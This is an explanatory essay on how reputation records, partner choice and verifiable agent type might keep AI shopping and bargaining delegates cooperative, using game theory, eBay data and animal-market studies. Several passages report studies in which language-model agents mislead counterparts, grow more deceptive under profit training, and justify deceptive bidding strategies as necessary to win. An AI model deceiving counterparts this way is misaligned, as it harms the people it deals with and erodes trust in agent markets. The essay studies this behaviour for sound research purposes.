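# Reputation, partner choice and verifiable agent type as supports for prosocial AI delegates

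## What AI delegates are and why exploiting others can pay

An AI delegate is an AI agent that deals with others on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. For example, it may look for a used bicycle, haggle over the price and close the deal without asking for approval. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent service, and the counterpart is the human or machine on the other side of the deal.

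Delegates have begun to spend real money, though not much. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay through the big card companies within limits the customer sets. It also reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Most claims about how delegates will treat one another are therefore forecasts, which researchers have tested in simulations and a few small trials.

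One of those trials is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week, the AI company let its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in once trading had started. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In one deal, a seller's agent offered a folding bicycle that was about ten years old. It said the bike needed some work, including on the tyres and latch, asked for around $75 and settled at $65.

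Suppose the seller's agent knows about the faulty latch but doesn't mention it. The buyer's agent cannot inspect the bike, and its principal learns of the fault when the frame folds on the road. A delegate that mentions the latch anyway is prosocial because it gives weight to the counterpart's interests, or deals fairly even when it could gain by cheating. One that hides the latch is exploitative, which means it gains by deceiving, overcharging or free-riding on counterparts. Hard bargaining without deception is harder to classify. In a parallel run of the same market, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, most likely because it was worse at bargaining.

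Current models mislead when they hold information the other side lacks. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some rounds, one side knew the other's limit price while the other side had only a rough range. A judge model scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in these rounds, which means they were misleading but mostly stopped short of flat lies. Yet misleading did not pay for informed sellers, who took only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, where game theory would give them most of the gains.

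The researchers then trained a smaller model, rewarding it only for its own profit. As a seller, it moved prices in its favor by 35% to 47% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price rose above the most the buyer could sensibly pay. The lies were about limit prices, which human hagglers often bluff about, so extending the result to hidden defects is an inference. Still, training for profit increased deception even though deception itself was not rewarded. When both buyer and seller were trained this way, they closed fewer deals and in some conditions lost up to 14% of the total gains.

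### The donation game

The simplest model of that loss is the donation game, in which one party decides whether to accept a cost *c* to give another party a larger benefit *b*. Accepting the cost is cooperation, and declining is defection. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats the game as the standard benchmark for research on reputation, because it isolates what an onlooker should conclude about someone from a single observed act.

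Put the bicycle into it. Say that mentioning the latch takes $10 off the price, and leaves the buyer $30 better off: the $10, plus $20 of damage that a cheap part fitted in time would have prevented. Counting in tens of dollars, *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. Delegates buy as well as sell, so let two of them each face such a choice at the same moment. The payoffs follow the scheme in LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*:

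| What the delegate earns | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Delegate defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a delegate 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Either way, the delegate gains 1 by saving the cost of cooperating. In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, two delegates that each pick their better option both earn 0, although both could have earned 2 by cooperating.

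A delegate earns more by defecting, however many of its counterparts cooperate. If a share *p* of them cooperate, a cooperative delegate earns 3*p* − 1 on average and a defecting one earns 3*p*. When nine in ten cooperate, those averages are 1.7 and 2.7. Both delegates earn more than they would if everyone defected, but the defector is still ahead by exactly 1. This is because the two parties are strangers who will not meet again, and no later counterpart hears what happened. Under those conditions, a delegate that hides the latch faces no consequences.

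### The selection worry

Suppose some principals run delegates that always disclose defects, and others run delegates that disclose defects only when it suits them. The second kind earns more per deal. Principals who compare results, or just copy a successful neighbour, switch to it, and providers tune their products to match what sells. This can happen even if no principal wishes anyone harm. As prosocial delegates become rarer, every delegate meets more cheats and everyone's earnings fall towards 0, but even then no single principal gains by switching back. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the general argument that a system that can behave responsibly when that is useful, without giving up other profitable actions, has an edge over a system under strict moral constraints.

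Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, formally model a version of this that reaches the bad outcome by a different route. People choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can either cooperate or defect, and their counterparts can see the choice. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same.

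If we use the bicycle's payoffs and set that extra satisfaction at 2, the two economists' formulas imply that cooperation without AI needs at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. Once the cooperation-only AI is available, any share above a fifth is enough, because a visible restriction is more credible than a stranger's promise. But selfish people can see the restriction too. With 40% conditional cooperators, those who adopt the cooperation-only AI earn 0.2 a deal on average, while the selfish earn 0.75. Both earn more than the 0 that everyone would get without AI. However, the model assumes that whichever disposition earns more will spread, so the share of conditional cooperators shrinks, and once it falls to a fifth, nobody uses the cooperation-only AI.

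In this model, the number of people inclined to cooperate shrinks, which is a slower and more speculative process than customers changing software. Selection among agents can be quick, at least in a simulation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty agents to answer arithmetic problems for pay. All ran on the same language model with differently worded instructions, and altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that charged agents for the length of their output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% within 25 rounds. No rule rewarded wrong answers, and the agents did not know that they were competing. Accuracy fell because it was associated with longer output, which cost money. The experiment did not measure honesty, but disclosing defects also costs money, so selection could remove that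 habit in the same way in a market that does not pay for it.

Two other results support this. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a simulated population of six language models in which models that earned more became more common. Recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, and the only one of the six that sometimes cooperated in them died out. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for contracts, such as building an online clothing shop, and adapted as they went, and deceptive strategies won. When asked to assess their own conduct, some agents classed it as deception and defended it as necessary to win.

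The weakest part of the worry is the assumption that principals will switch to delegates that earn more. They can only do so if they can tell which delegates those are, and in Project Deal they often could not. Anthropic had secretly given some participants a stronger model and some a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, at a median price of $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of their deals the same with either model, and of the 28 who had each model once, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. A firm that closes thousands of deals and keeps accounts will notice differences that someone selling one bicycle misses, so selection for better earners would probably start among firms. Victims can also fail to notice when a delegate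 exploits them. A buyer who never finds out that the seller's agent knew about the latch has no reason to avoid that agent next time.

### What refusal would have to do

A counterpart that could recognise a defector beforehand would do better to walk away, since walking away earns 0 and dealing with a defector earns −1. Suppose cooperative counterparts turn a defector away with probability *q*. The defector then earns 3(1 − *q*) on average, while a cooperative delegate among the same counterparts earns 2. The defector earns less once *q* is more than one third or, for any costs and benefits, more than *c*/*b*. Cooperation can therefore earn more than defection even if counterparts fail to turn most defectors away. This calculation assumes, optimistically, that nobody turns away an honest delegate by mistake and that refusing costs nothing.

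Adding a right to refuse partners helps in Ao and Wu's model. In one equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, everyone adopts the cooperation-only AI and declines to deal with anyone who has not. Selfish people adopt it too, because they would otherwise have no one to trade with, and they then earn the same as everyone else. The same rules also allow other equilibria in which selfish people still earn more, and the right to refuse does not determine which equilibrium a population will reach.

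Whether refusal makes exploitation unprofitable then depends largely on what a counterpart knows and is able to do. It might consult a record of how the delegate has treated others. Such records shape the delegate's reputation, which is what others believe about its likely conduct. The counterpart might also have other partners to turn to, so that leaving one deal does not mean going without. The ability to pick, refuse or leave a counterpart is called partner choice. Or the counterpart might ask for proof of the delegate's agent type, which is the model, instructions, objective and tools that determine how the delegate behaves.

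Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly need much less, only their own memories and a fair chance of meeting again. Biologists and game theorists call this direct reciprocity. The standard example, which LaPorte and colleagues also use, is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other side did last time. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a delegate that always defects earns 3 once and 0 ever after, while one that always cooperates earns 2 every time. Cooperating earns more if the chance of another round is above one third, which is again *c*/*b*. Tewolde gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service today to keep a valuable buyer.

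A delegate that shops for a household may meet a thousand sellers once each, so its own memory is of little use. Indirect reciprocity means cooperating with those who have cooperated with others, as when buyers check a seller's ratings before a first purchase. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a good reputation gives people a reason to cooperate even with individuals they are unlikely to meet again. But indirect reciprocity depends on other people's information, which has to be accurate, reach those who need it and be linked to the right party.

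The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. In an example from *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), Alice has had only good dealings with Bob but sees him defect on others, and she must decide how to treat him next time. Studies suggest that people usually combine the two kinds of evidence, but rely on their own experience when they do not trust what they hear.

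Some people rely on shared records, expecting that a delegate whose conduct anyone can look up will lose more in future business than it gains by cheating. Others rely on delegates competing to be fairer than one another so that counterparts will choose them. Advocates of verification want each delegate to prove what its principal and provider have told it to do, so that even a newcomer can earn trust. Sceptics argue that none of this will work without something enforceable, such as a contract, a deposit that a cheating delegate forfeits, or legal liability.

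## The view that shared records of conduct will protect cooperative agents

People ask around before they deal with a stranger, so a trader who cheats one customer can lose others. If delegates did the same, a seller's agent that hid the faulty latch would save $10 on that sale and then lose business from buyers it had never met. Nobody would have to order the agent to be honest. The buyers would not need to be public-spirited either, because turning away a known cheat protects them.

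### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and one player in each pair decides whether to cooperate in the donation game. Every player has a public image score, which starts at 0, rises by one when the player cooperates and falls by one when it declines. A player's strategy is the lowest score at which it will cooperate with a counterpart. With a threshold of 0, for example, a player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who has cooperated at least as often as they have declined.

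In one simulation, 100 players started with random thresholds and each had two or three encounters in a lifetime, so the same two players almost never met twice. Players who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, the strictest of the cooperative strategies. But the benefit was ten times the cost, which made cooperation easier than it would be with the bicycle.

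That simulation also let everyone see every score. To relax this, Nowak and Sigmund gave each player a chance *q* of knowing its counterpart's record, and simplified the record to "good" or "bad" according to the player's last choice. Discriminators, in their terminology, cooperate unless they know that the counterpart's record is bad. Now put a single defector among discriminators. Over one turn as the chooser and one as the receiver, a discriminator pays *c* and gets *b*. The defector pays nothing, but once its record is bad it gets *b* only from players who don't know about it. The discriminator earns more if

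*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the defector and the discriminator earn the same when counterparts know one third of the records. The break-even point for refusals in general is also one third, because here a counterpart refuses exactly when it knows the record. If counterparts know a quarter of the records, the defector earns 2.25 and the discriminator earns 2. If they know half, the defector earns 1.5, less than the discriminator.

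This comparison leaves out the defector's first few encounters, when its record is still clean and everyone cooperates with it. For cooperation to outweigh that early advantage, the average number of encounters in a lifetime has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the bicycle's payoffs, the threshold is 2 encounters if counterparts know every record, 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40%. A delegate that expects to make only a few more deals under the same name therefore has little reason to protect its record.

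Enough counterparts also have to check the records. If only a share *x* of the population are discriminators and lifetimes are long, the condition becomes *qx* > *c*/*b*. Suppose *c*/*b* is one third. When counterparts can find half of the records, two thirds of them have to be discriminators, and below that share defectors take over. Even when every record is available, a market can stay exploitative if fewer than a third of its members act on the records.

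It is hard to keep *q* high through word of mouth as a group grows. When about ten random onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The argument for a shared record is strongest in large groups, because looking up a stranger takes no more effort in a market of a million than in a village.

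### Why refusing a cheat can look like cheating

Suppose a buyer's agent learns that a seller is a known cheat and backs out. Under image scoring, the record shows only that the agent declined, so its score falls. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge this problem. In their simplified model, refusing saves the agent 1 but leaves it with a bad record until its next turn to choose. On average, it will be in the recipient's position once before then, so it loses 3*q*. The agent therefore loses more than it saves whenever *q* is above one third, which is exactly the condition under which records deter defectors.

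A self-interested agent would then do better to cooperate with everyone, including cheats. In long simulations, players who cooperate with everyone can gradually replace discriminators. Defectors then move in to exploit them, and discriminators eventually recover and drive the defectors out again. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) recounts that later theorists found image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to cooperate when they intend to.

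*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) compares image scoring with the standing rule that the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986. Under Sugden's rule, everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone who is also in good standing, so refusing to help a cheat does not harm the refuser's standing.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *How should we define goodness?* (2004), searched for every rule of this kind that can sustain cooperation. A verdict of good or bad can depend on what an agent did, its own record and its counterpart's record. That makes eight possible situations, and so 256 ways of judging. There are also 16 ways of acting on the two records, which gives 4,096 combinations. Only eight of the ways of judging, known as the "leading eight", could support a cooperative population that no different way of acting can invade.

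Under all eight rules, an agent earns a good record by cooperating with a good counterpart and a bad record by refusing one. An agent with a good record keeps it after refusing a bad counterpart, and an agent with a bad record can recover by cooperating with a good counterpart. The eight differ on other cases involving a bad counterpart, such as whether helping one is acceptable. Of the four commonly compared rules in the table, simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight, while image scoring and shunning do not.

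| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good counterpart | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good counterpart | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Cooperated with a bad counterpart | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad counterpart | bad | good | good | bad |

An agent that meets a cheat loses reputation under the shunning rule whatever it does, but under stern judging only if it helps the cheat. In a simulation by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006, *Stern-Judging*), stern judging emerged when groups with different rules competed.

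The standing rule needs more information than image scoring, which requires only a list of what each agent did. It also requires the counterpart's record at the time of each act. That record depended on how the counterpart had treated others, whose records mattered in turn. Some of the leading eight rules also consider the agent's own earlier record. A central record-keeper can avoid tracing all this back by storing one current verdict for each agent and updating it after every encounter.

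The analysis of the leading eight assumes an arrangement of this sort, in which a central authority assigns each verdict and the whole population adopts it (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021, *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*). If agents instead judge privately from what they happen to see, their disagreements multiply, and simulations suggest that the leading eight then no longer sustain cooperation. So the theory supports shared verdicts much more firmly than reputation in general.

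### What buyers paid for a record on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other after a sale as positive, neutral or negative. In the early 2000s, every listing showed the seller's score, which was their positive ratings minus their negative ones. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what that score was worth. One of them, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of vintage postcard lots and opened seven new seller accounts. He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established account and the other to a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks, with the same information and the same service.

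Across the 198 pairs analysed, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. He sold 63% of the lots he listed under his own name and 56% of those he listed under new names, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The same man prepared every lot, so better goods or service cannot explain the premium. Loyal customers may explain part of it, since people who had left him feedback before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding under his own name and 11% under the new names.

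On a $75 bicycle, the 8.1% premium is about $6, so a seller that saved $10 by hiding the latch and lost the premium as a result would be worse off after two more sales at that price. This assumes that one complaint would destroy the premium, which a second experiment gives reason to doubt. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying the goods were not as described. They then listed 35 more matched pairs. Accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and accounts without them sold 16, with no significant difference in what buyers would pay.

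A test this small could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers guessed that most buyers looked at the total score and never clicked through to the complaints. They cite a later study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. Buyers seem to reward a long record, but whether they punish a bad one may depend on how prominently the site shows it.

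### Why AI agents might suit shared records

A delegate can read a counterpart's whole history before every deal, including the complaints that a human shopper skips. It can also report on every deal, whereas only about half of eBay's buyers left a rating. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that online markets can tally ratings and send them to millions of people at almost no cost, while word of mouth loses much of the information.

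*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system built on this view. Agents increasingly keep memories of past work, but those memories are mostly private, so each agent has to learn for itself which services fail or mislead. Cairn pools these lessons in a shared log. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, then files a rating between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless) and can add written reasons. A small model can write the rating automatically from a transcript of the interaction. Earlier reputation systems for web services never got beyond prototypes because too few people rated anything. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues expect agents to supply the missing ratings.

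Cairn's formula limits the effect of any single rating. An unrated agent scores 0.5, with a separate confidence figure of zero. One rating of 0 lowers the score only to 0.46, while ten in quick succession lower it to about 0.18. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so without new ones that 0.18 would rise to 0.28 after three days and 0.48 after twelve. This rapid decay makes sense for a faulty tool, which its makers may repair. But it also lets a delegate that cheats return almost to an unrated agent's score after two weeks without ratings, and an honest delegate's good record fades just as quickly.

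The researchers tested the scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. It worked well as long as most raters were honest, and the scores of unreliable agents matched their true success rates to within 0.017 on average. When agents picked counterparts at random, Cairn scored a perfect 1.00 on a standard measure of detecting liars. Detection fell to 0.07 when agents applied the scores too strictly, dealing only with counterparts whose score and confidence were above a minimum, because nobody dealt with the suspects and no new evidence came in. Liars do little harm while they are excluded, but a minimum for confidence also excludes newcomers, however honest they are.

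Cairn's score also shares the flaw of image scoring. The formula uses each rater's account of the encounter but not the rater's own record. A cheat that gives an agent a bad rating for turning it away lowers that agent's score as much as an honest customer's bad rating would. The log may contain the reasons for a refusal, which other agents could read, but the formula does not use them.

Shared logs are more useful if agents judge the same conduct alike, and there is some evidence that they do. Chard and colleagues had a model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A model from another developer then rated 3,306 of the same comments. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85 and differed most on comments of middling quality. But these were ratings of public posts, and it is harder to judge whether a seller's agent knew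 about a latch.

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models how a consistent artificial judge might help people who judge inconsistently. The punishment dilemma arises when opinions are private. An onlooker who sees a refusal may not know that the refused party had cheated, so the onlooker thinks badly of the refuser and refuses to help it, and someone else may misread that refusal too. The model has 100 simulated people who always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only with those they consider good, and who tend to copy whoever earns more. With people alone, cooperation stayed close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, even when the benefit was much larger than the cost. It was higher under image scoring but stayed below 65%.

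Pires and Santos then added an artificial agent that cooperates only with people it considers good, and varied the share of encounters that involve it. A small share was enough to produce a lot of cooperation under simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, the share had to be larger, and cooperation then jumped until nearly everyone cooperated. The agent meets far more people than any one person does and judges them from its own dealings, so it can tell defectors from cooperators well. It refuses to cooperate with defectors, which cuts their earnings. People's own opinions of cooperators and defectors also move further apart, which helps them refuse defectors too.

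The study involved no human subjects, and its artificial agent is very unlike a delegate. It has no principal to earn money for, never changes its strategy, and holds a single opinion of each person. Delegates working for rival principals would have reasons to disagree about a person, or to claim that they did. The simulated people also came to depend on the agent. Once cooperation took hold, most of them stopped checking reputations and cooperated with everybody, leaving the agent to deal with cheats.

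The result also depended on the agent being willing to refuse cooperation. When Pires and Santos replaced it with one that always cooperates, people cooperated less with each other under image scoring and simple standing. Pires (2025) describes the same pattern in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, using a model with public reputations in which unconditional cooperators encouraged people to defect. A prosocial delegate that treats known cheats the same as everyone else would therefore make cheating more profitable.

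## The view that competition for partners will reward cooperative agents

Shared records deter cheats only if others refuse to deal with those cheats, and under image scoring each refusal damages the refuser's own record. A buyer's agent choosing among ten sellers of similar bicycles avoids this problem because it can cooperate with the seller it picks without defecting on the other nine. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) point out in *The benefits of being seen to help others* that image scoring becomes more stable when people can select whom they help. Those who rely on competition also expect it to encourage generosity. The nine sellers who lost the sale have a reason to make a better offer next time, so a merely honest seller can lose business to a generous one.

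### Biological markets

The idea comes from the study of animals, plants and microbes, which exchange food, protection or cleaning with no courts to enforce a deal. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, argued that such partnerships have much in common with trade between two classes of people, such as producers and consumers. A deal has to benefit both sides and also beat their alternatives. A later review, *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016), illustrates this with a basket of cherries. Buying it benefits both the shopper and the farmer, but the shopper will refuse if another farmer offers a better deal or if picking cherries oneself takes little effort.

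The website *Biological Markets* lists some consequences of partner choice. Traders compete to be chosen by outbidding one another, which raises the value of what they offer. Supply and demand set the rate of exchange. Traders can also advertise, and the advertising may be false. Hammerstein and Noë describe an experiment in which researchers let one low-ranking female vervet monkey provide food for her group, and the others groomed her in return. Once a second female could provide food too, the others groomed the first significantly less.

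Before the 1990s, most biologists modelled cooperation as direct reciprocity between two animals that could retaliate against each other but not leave. A victim that retaliates by no longer cooperating also loses whatever the relationship was still worth. A victim that can leave finds another partner instead, and the partner it deserts suffers much as it would from retaliation. Hammerstein and Noë therefore see partner choice as an extension of the older models. They also think that almost half a century of research has produced few convincing examples of animals cooperating through retaliation alone, while the evidence for partner choice keeps growing. They are not neutral judges of this, because they founded the rival theory.

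### From avoiding cheats to outdoing rivals

If buyers only avoid cheats, a seller gains nothing by being more generous than a minimum standard requires, but if buyers compare sellers, the best rival sets that standard. In 1998 the biologist Gilbert Roberts named the resulting contest competitive altruism, which means trying to be more generous than rivals in order to win partners. Hammerstein and Noë describe this as trying to be the "best Samaritan" on the block. *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* defines a trader's market value as the benefits it is able and willing to provide to others.

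According to Roberts and colleagues, the theory assumes that partners differ in ability or intentions, that others can observe their helpful acts, and that people can choose whom to deal with next. A helper may lose money at first and recover it later through a profitable partnership. In models of indirect reciprocity, onlookers must give something up to reward a helper. Partner choice requires less of them because they profit from picking a generous partner.

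Suppose two sellers have similar bicycles, both with the faulty latch. Neither would sell for less than $45, so a sale at $75 gains the seller $30. If both hide the fault, each gets half the buyers and averages $15 per buyer in the market. If one seller starts mentioning the latch, the price drops by $10 and that seller gains $20 a sale. The seller who discloses comes out ahead if more than three quarters of the buyers choose that bicycle. The other seller then averages less than $7.50 per buyer and would do better to disclose too, which would split the buyers evenly again and bring the average to $10.

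Competition can push the sellers beyond honesty. One seller could add a right to return the bike, at an average cost of $4 a sale. This is profitable if more than 62.5% of buyers respond, and the rival then does better by matching it. Both sellers end up with $8 per buyer, about half of what they earned when both hid the fault, and the buyers get the rest.

In general, suppose a sale is worth *v* to the seller and fairness costs *c* a sale. Fairness pays only if it multiplies the seller's share of buyers by more than

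*v*/(*v* − *c*).

With *v* = 30 and *c* = 10, the factor is 1.5, so one of ten equal sellers would have to increase its share of buyers from 10% to 15%. If *v* is only 15, the factor is 3, and one of two equal sellers would need 150% of the buyers, which is impossible. Strong price competition lowers *v* and so makes it harder for sellers to profit from honesty, unless buyers care about honesty a great deal.

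### What people do when others can choose them

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested whether people compete in this way. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, summarise the design. Two people could each donate between $0 and $10, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. This newcomer was either paired at random without knowing the donations, paired at random knowing them, or allowed to choose a partner knowing them. People gave more when the newcomer could choose, and newcomers more often chose the more generous person. Barclay and Willer also found that people grew more sceptical of generosity when someone had a lot to gain by faking it.

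A larger study failed to reproduce the extra generosity. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, used the same three versions with 902 people recruited online. Each had $0.50 and could spend up to $0.45 of it if a stranger split some money unfairly with someone else. Some could use it to compensate the victim, while others could only fine the stranger. They spent about 5 cents more when their next partner would see what they had done, and about 8 cents more when that partner could also choose between them and a rival. The 3-cent difference was not statistically significant, so most of the effect seems to come from visibility alone. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the chosen person in the earlier experiment was sure to receive new money, while in theirs it depended on how much the chooser entrusted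 to them. Sellers in real markets face similar uncertainty about what they will gain from being chosen.

The choosers, however, behaved much as the theory predicts. When two people had spent different amounts on helping, choosers picked the bigger spender in 63 of 65 cases. They picked the bigger spender on fines in only 36 of 56, presumably because a fine may come from spite as well as fairness. The preference for helpers was justified, since people who had spent more on helping also returned a larger share of the money partners entrusted to them. In this experiment, partner choice did more to sort people than to make them generous. Sorting may be enough to reward prosocial delegates, but it doesn't push the others to improve.

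The experimenters told all these choosers exactly what each person had done. In Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021), *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, 160 students had to rely largely on one another's reports. They played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 50 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared out equally. Players got back less than 0.4 points for each point they contributed, so keeping everything was the selfish choice.

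After the ten rounds, the students spent five minutes sending one another preset messages, such as "I know that [player] cooperates" or "Someone told me that [player] cooperates." They then repeated the sequence in new groups. Two randomly chosen leaders then picked teams for a final round with a multiplier of 3. In half of the sessions both teams earned money from that round, and in the other half only the team that contributed more did.

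Students contributed more in the competitive sessions, and the gap widened as the final selection approached. In those sessions, students who contributed more also sent more truthful messages. Across all sessions, the share of truthful messages was about 4 percentage points higher for each 10-point increase in average contribution, but contributions explained only about 6% of the variation in truthfulness. Overall, messages were no more truthful in the competitive sessions than in the others. Leaders picked teams in both kinds of session, so the comparison shows the effect of teams competing for pay, not of partner choice itself.

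The result is relevant to whether delegates can trust what others report about a seller. In both kinds of session, just over 60% of first-hand messages were truthful. Another 22% were false, and in most of the rest the sender claimed to know someone they had never played with. Messages that began with "Someone told me", which let senders avoid responsibility for a lie, were false 39% of the time.

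### When the fair partner is not the able one

People may still choose a stingy partner with plenty over a generous one with little to offer. Raihani and Barclay (2016) tested this trade-off in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*. They gave some people $2.50 and others $0.50, and each sent either half ("fair") or a fifth ("stingy") to a stranger. Then 489 choosers each saw what two of these people had done and picked one to divide a new sum with them. The choosers also knew how likely the rich and poor partners were to swap sums before that second round.

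| The two partners | Chance of a swap | Picked the rich one | Picked the poor one | Expected payment from rich / poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | 10% | 79% | 9% | $1.15 / $0.35 |
| Rich but stingy, poor but fair | 10% | 37% | 49% | $0.46 / $0.35 |
| Rich but stingy, poor but fair | 50% | 12% | 74% | $0.30 / $0.75 |

The remaining choosers had no preference. In the middle row, 57% of those with a preference chose the fair partner, although choosing the stingy partner would have earned them 11 cents more on average. That share is not significantly different from an even split, so it is weak evidence that people will pay for fairness. Raihani and Barclay suggest that some choosers wanted to punish the stingy partner. A delegate choosing a partner for its principal has no obvious reason to spend the principal's money on punishment.

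When wealth was likely to change, the fair partner won 86%. The bicycle seller who mentions the latch needs its share of buyers to rise by half. The fair partner's lead over an even split would be enough for that when wealth is unstable, but far too small when it is stable. For delegates, wealth corresponds to whatever else makes a seller attractive, such as lower costs, more stock or faster delivery. A seller whose costs are permanently lower can do well despite a reputation for stinginess. Fairness matters more when sellers are otherwise similar, or when nobody knows who will be cheapest next month.

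### What delegates would compete on

A person shopping for a bicycle might compare three or four before getting tired of it, while a delegate could ask a hundred sellers for their price, return terms and a list of known faults. Sellers can compete on anything that appears in their replies. Prices and return terms are easy to compare, but honesty about faults is harder to judge, since a seller who hides a fault sends a cleaner list than one who admits it. Buyers who pick the best-looking reply will reward sellers who hide faults, and in some experiments language-model buyers look mostly at price.

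A seller could signal honesty by promising to pay the buyer $30 if the buyer finds a fault that the seller knew about and left out. The promise costs an honest seller nothing. A dishonest seller saves $10 by hiding the latch but loses $30 whenever the buyer finds out and can prove it, so making the promise loses money on average if that happens more than a third of the time. Roberts and colleagues give the general principle that a signal is honest when sending it benefits one type of sender more than another, and that expense alone does not make it honest. But the promise only works if someone enforces it, and competition alone won't do that.

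An offer cannot show how a seller will behave after the sale or whether faults will turn up months later. Only the two parties learn of these things unless one of them tells somebody, so buyers who want to compare sellers on them need a shared record or reliable gossip.

Even an accurate record of past generosity may be a poor guide to what a delegate will do next. Roberts and colleagues assume that helpful acts predict later ones, which they consider reasonable if, for example, behaviour is hard to change. In Raihani and Barclay's experiment, 268 of the 298 people who divided money sent the same share both times. They did not know that anyone would judge them by their first division, so they had no reason to feign generosity. But a principal can rewrite a delegate's instructions in a minute. The principal could have the delegate deal generously on twenty cheap sales and cheat on an expensive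 one, or stop being generous once it has won a long contract. A customer's threat to leave restrains a supplier who delivers every week much more than someone selling a single bicycle.

It is also unclear who would receive the reward. The seller pays the $10 cost of disclosure, and gains if buyers can recognise that seller's delegate and prefer it. If buyers can recognise only the model or the brand, everyone who uses it shares the reputation. A seller who is one of a provider's thousand customers then pays the full $10 for a thousandth of the benefit, and would rather let the other 999 disclose. The provider benefits from all thousand sellers' conduct, so it has a stronger reason to make disclosure the default.

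But the provider also has to please principals, who want good prices. A delegate therefore competes in two markets, one for principals and one for counterparts. In Project Deal, participants often failed to notice that a weaker model had got them worse prices. If that is typical, a provider could make its delegates fairer to counterparts at its customers' expense without losing many customers, at least among people who sell things only occasionally.

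Competition for partners can also make delegates more generous than their principals would want. In one type of bargaining experiment that Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues describe, several people made offers to one person who could accept only one, and the offers rose rapidly. When the researchers ran a similar contest with chimpanzees, the chimpanzees tended to raise their offers within a session, but on average they offered no more than when they had no rival. They also seldom outbid a rival when that would have left them with less than the chimpanzee receiving the offer. A principal can set a similar limit by giving its delegate a minimum selling price, such as $45.

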